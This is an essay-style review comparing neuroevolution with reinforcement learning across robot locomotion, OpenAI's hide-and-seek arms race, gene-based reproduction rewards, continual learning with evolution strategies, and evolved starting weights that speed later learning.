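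In *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?*, Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) changed a robot's body but kept its task the same. The robot had to pass seven markers in a maze in the right order. Networks evolved by NEAT passed five markers on average when the body was a sphere that motors pushed across the floor, but only one when it was a legged "ant". An ant must coordinate its legs before it can explore the maze, so its score shows little of the difference between a good and a bad navigator.

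In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, the most demanding world produced the most useful bodies. Those bodies could evolve to suit the task, and each network had millions of steps to learn to control its body. The ant's body in the maze was fixed. The two results seem to conflict, but whether a realistic body helps or hinders evolution may depend on whether evolution can shape that body.

### Hide-and-seek without evolution

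The best-known arms race between artificial agents comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, in which Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. They used PPO, which relies on gradient descent rather than evolution. All the agents shared the same network, so there was no population of different networks for selection to act on.

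One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40% the seekers could not move and neither team earned rewards. After that, the hiders received a reward of +1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team earned anything for touching objects.

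| Games played | Side that gained | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase, and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Build a shelter from boxes and lock it |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use a ramp to jump into the shelter |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
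| Later | Hiders | Lock all the boxes before building the shelter |

This is good evidence that an arms race does not require evolution. The hiders still built shelters and had added new precautions, so the later strategies don't look like a return to earlier ones.

The evidence that competition was necessary is weaker. In the closest comparison, agents without opponents were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. They moved boxes around when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it used a fuller description of the world. This comparison removed the opponents but also changed the reward. A more direct test would keep the hide-and-seek rewards and stop one team from learning. *Co-Evolving Complexity* stopped one side from learning in its attackers-and-defenders experiment, and the other side soon stopped developing new strategies.

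The environment also affected which strategies appeared. When Baker and colleagues made the arena less random, fewer of the strategies appeared, and some hiders learned to run away behind a box instead of building a shelter. The designers had also supplied boxes, ramps and locks that were well suited to this contest. Seekers could ride on boxes only because agents could push themselves along without touching the ground, so a seeker standing on a box could grab it and move it, which a person cannot do. The last two strategies in the table therefore depended on a loophole in the physics, and without it the arms race might have ended when the hiders learned to lock the ramps.

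Baker and colleagues then trained the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. On three of them, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and reached slightly higher scores than untrained agents or agents rewarded for exploration. On the fourth, keeping track of hidden boxes, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than those rewarded for exploration. On the fifth, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than untrained agents, even though hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect the networks had mixed their skills together in a way that made each one hard to reuse.

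### Rewarding agents for reproducing

Researchers have replaced evolution with learning in survival worlds as well as in hide-and-seek, even though success in a survival world means leaving offspring. In *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) rewarded agents for the survival and reproduction of their genes, including copies carried by relatives, so helping a close relative earned more than helping a distant one, as Hamilton's rule would suggest. In two simple worlds, agents that learned from this reward became better at surviving and reproducing than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm.

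Abrantes and colleagues give a plausible reason. The evolutionary algorithm uses only the result of an agent's life, while reinforcement learning also uses the sequence of situations and actions that led to it. If an agent eats well for 500 steps and then walks into danger, reinforcement learning can change its response to that danger without disturbing the rest of its behaviour, whereas selection acts on the whole network at once.

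No animal receives such a reward. Evolution had to produce the pleasures and pains that animals learn from, and these can mislead an animal when its surroundings change. The experiment therefore suggests that learning can find behaviour suited to a survival world once someone supplies the right goal, but it doesn't explain how that goal could arise without a designer.

### When tasks come in sequence

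Evolution has done better in some experiments where the task changes. A 2025 comparison by Nisioti and colleagues used parity, a logic task in which a network must report whether an odd number of its inputs are on. Networks started with two inputs and received another each time they solved the current level. NEAT reached the final level, which had six inputs, while PPO got no further than the first. When the researchers gave both methods the six-input problem from the start, PPO solved it perfectly and NEAT did slightly worse than before.

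An easy start thus helped evolution but trapped the learner. In such cases, researchers can't assume that a constraint will affect one method the way it affects the other.

The networks did not have to grow to benefit from the sequence, since CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that changes only the weights, also solved every level. It also completed a harder logic task on which NEAT stopped at the fifth of nine levels. However, the comparison included only PPO and one variant of it, and left out other learning methods designed for changing tasks.

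In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) added three of those methods and compared them with evolution strategies, which Qiu and colleagues used on language models, and with a genetic algorithm that keeps and mutates the best networks. Each run had either twenty tasks in a row or two tasks that alternated ten times. Between tasks, the researchers shifted the sensor readings, altered the physics or reversed the effects of the actions.

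A method's score was its performance at the end of each task minus what it had forgotten by the end of the run. A network that reached 0.9 and then lost 0.5 would score 0.4, less than one that reached 0.7 and lost 0.1. In 8 of the 18 settings, evolution strategies had the best score and a clear lead over every learning method. No learning method had a comparable lead over the evolutionary methods in any setting. The genetic algorithm adapted best to new tasks but forgot more than evolution strategies did.

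Nisioti and colleagues propose an explanation based on noise. For example, a network with one weight might score 100 within 0.1 of one value (a narrow peak), 80 within 1 of another value (a wide plateau), and zero everywhere else. A method that uses only the network's own score favours the peak. Evolution strategies instead score copies of the network with noise added to the weight. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the copies average about 16 when the network is at the centre of the peak and about 76 when it is at the centre of the plateau, so evolution strategies favour the plateau. When the plateaus of two tasks overlap, a single network can solve both.

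To check this, the researchers added noise to the finished networks and counted how many of the altered copies still solved both the current task and the next. Methods with more such copies tended to score better. The researchers also tested a population of PPO learners in which copies of the strongest replaced the weakest. This population had no clear lead in any setting either, so having a population was not enough to produce one.

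This is only qualified support for the claim that evolution matters. Evolution strategies have no crossover and no lasting population, and in effect they estimate a gradient. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that if the advantage comes from testing noisy copies, a gradient-based learner that did the same might share it. Their method also failed in two control tasks with reversed actions. After the switch, all the noisy copies scored about the same, so selection had no useful differences to act on, and the network learned only one version of the task.

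### Evolving networks that learn

Evolution shapes the brain that an animal starts learning with. It also shaped the brains that Heesom-Green and colleagues' foragers started learning with.

In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) studied how evolution changes a network's starting weights. In each generation, the program scored every network after brief training by gradient descent. The best networks passed on the weights they had started with, plus some random noise. Selection therefore favoured networks that learned well, whether or not they could do the task before training.

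One task was to learn which attributes belong to various plants and animals. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the training data to reach the required accuracy. A network evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148, although before training it was no better at the task than its earliest ancestors. This is consistent with the Baldwin effect, the idea that evolution and learning can speed each other up even when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

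Evolving the networks took far more training than it saved any one of them, because every network in every generation had to be trained. This is worthwhile only if many later learners benefit, as they do in a species. Combining evolution with gradient descent also did badly on a pole-balancing task. Evolution alone and gradient descent alone both kept the pole upright for the full 1,000 steps, while networks evolved to learn dropped it after about five steps when tested without further training.

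Two further tests would help interpret the faster learning. One is to evolve a group with parents chosen at random, because random noise can make weights larger over thousands of generations, and this might change the speed of learning even without selection. The other is to train the evolved networks on a different set of objects. They learned about the same plants and animals as their ancestors, and may have inherited a good starting point for only that set.
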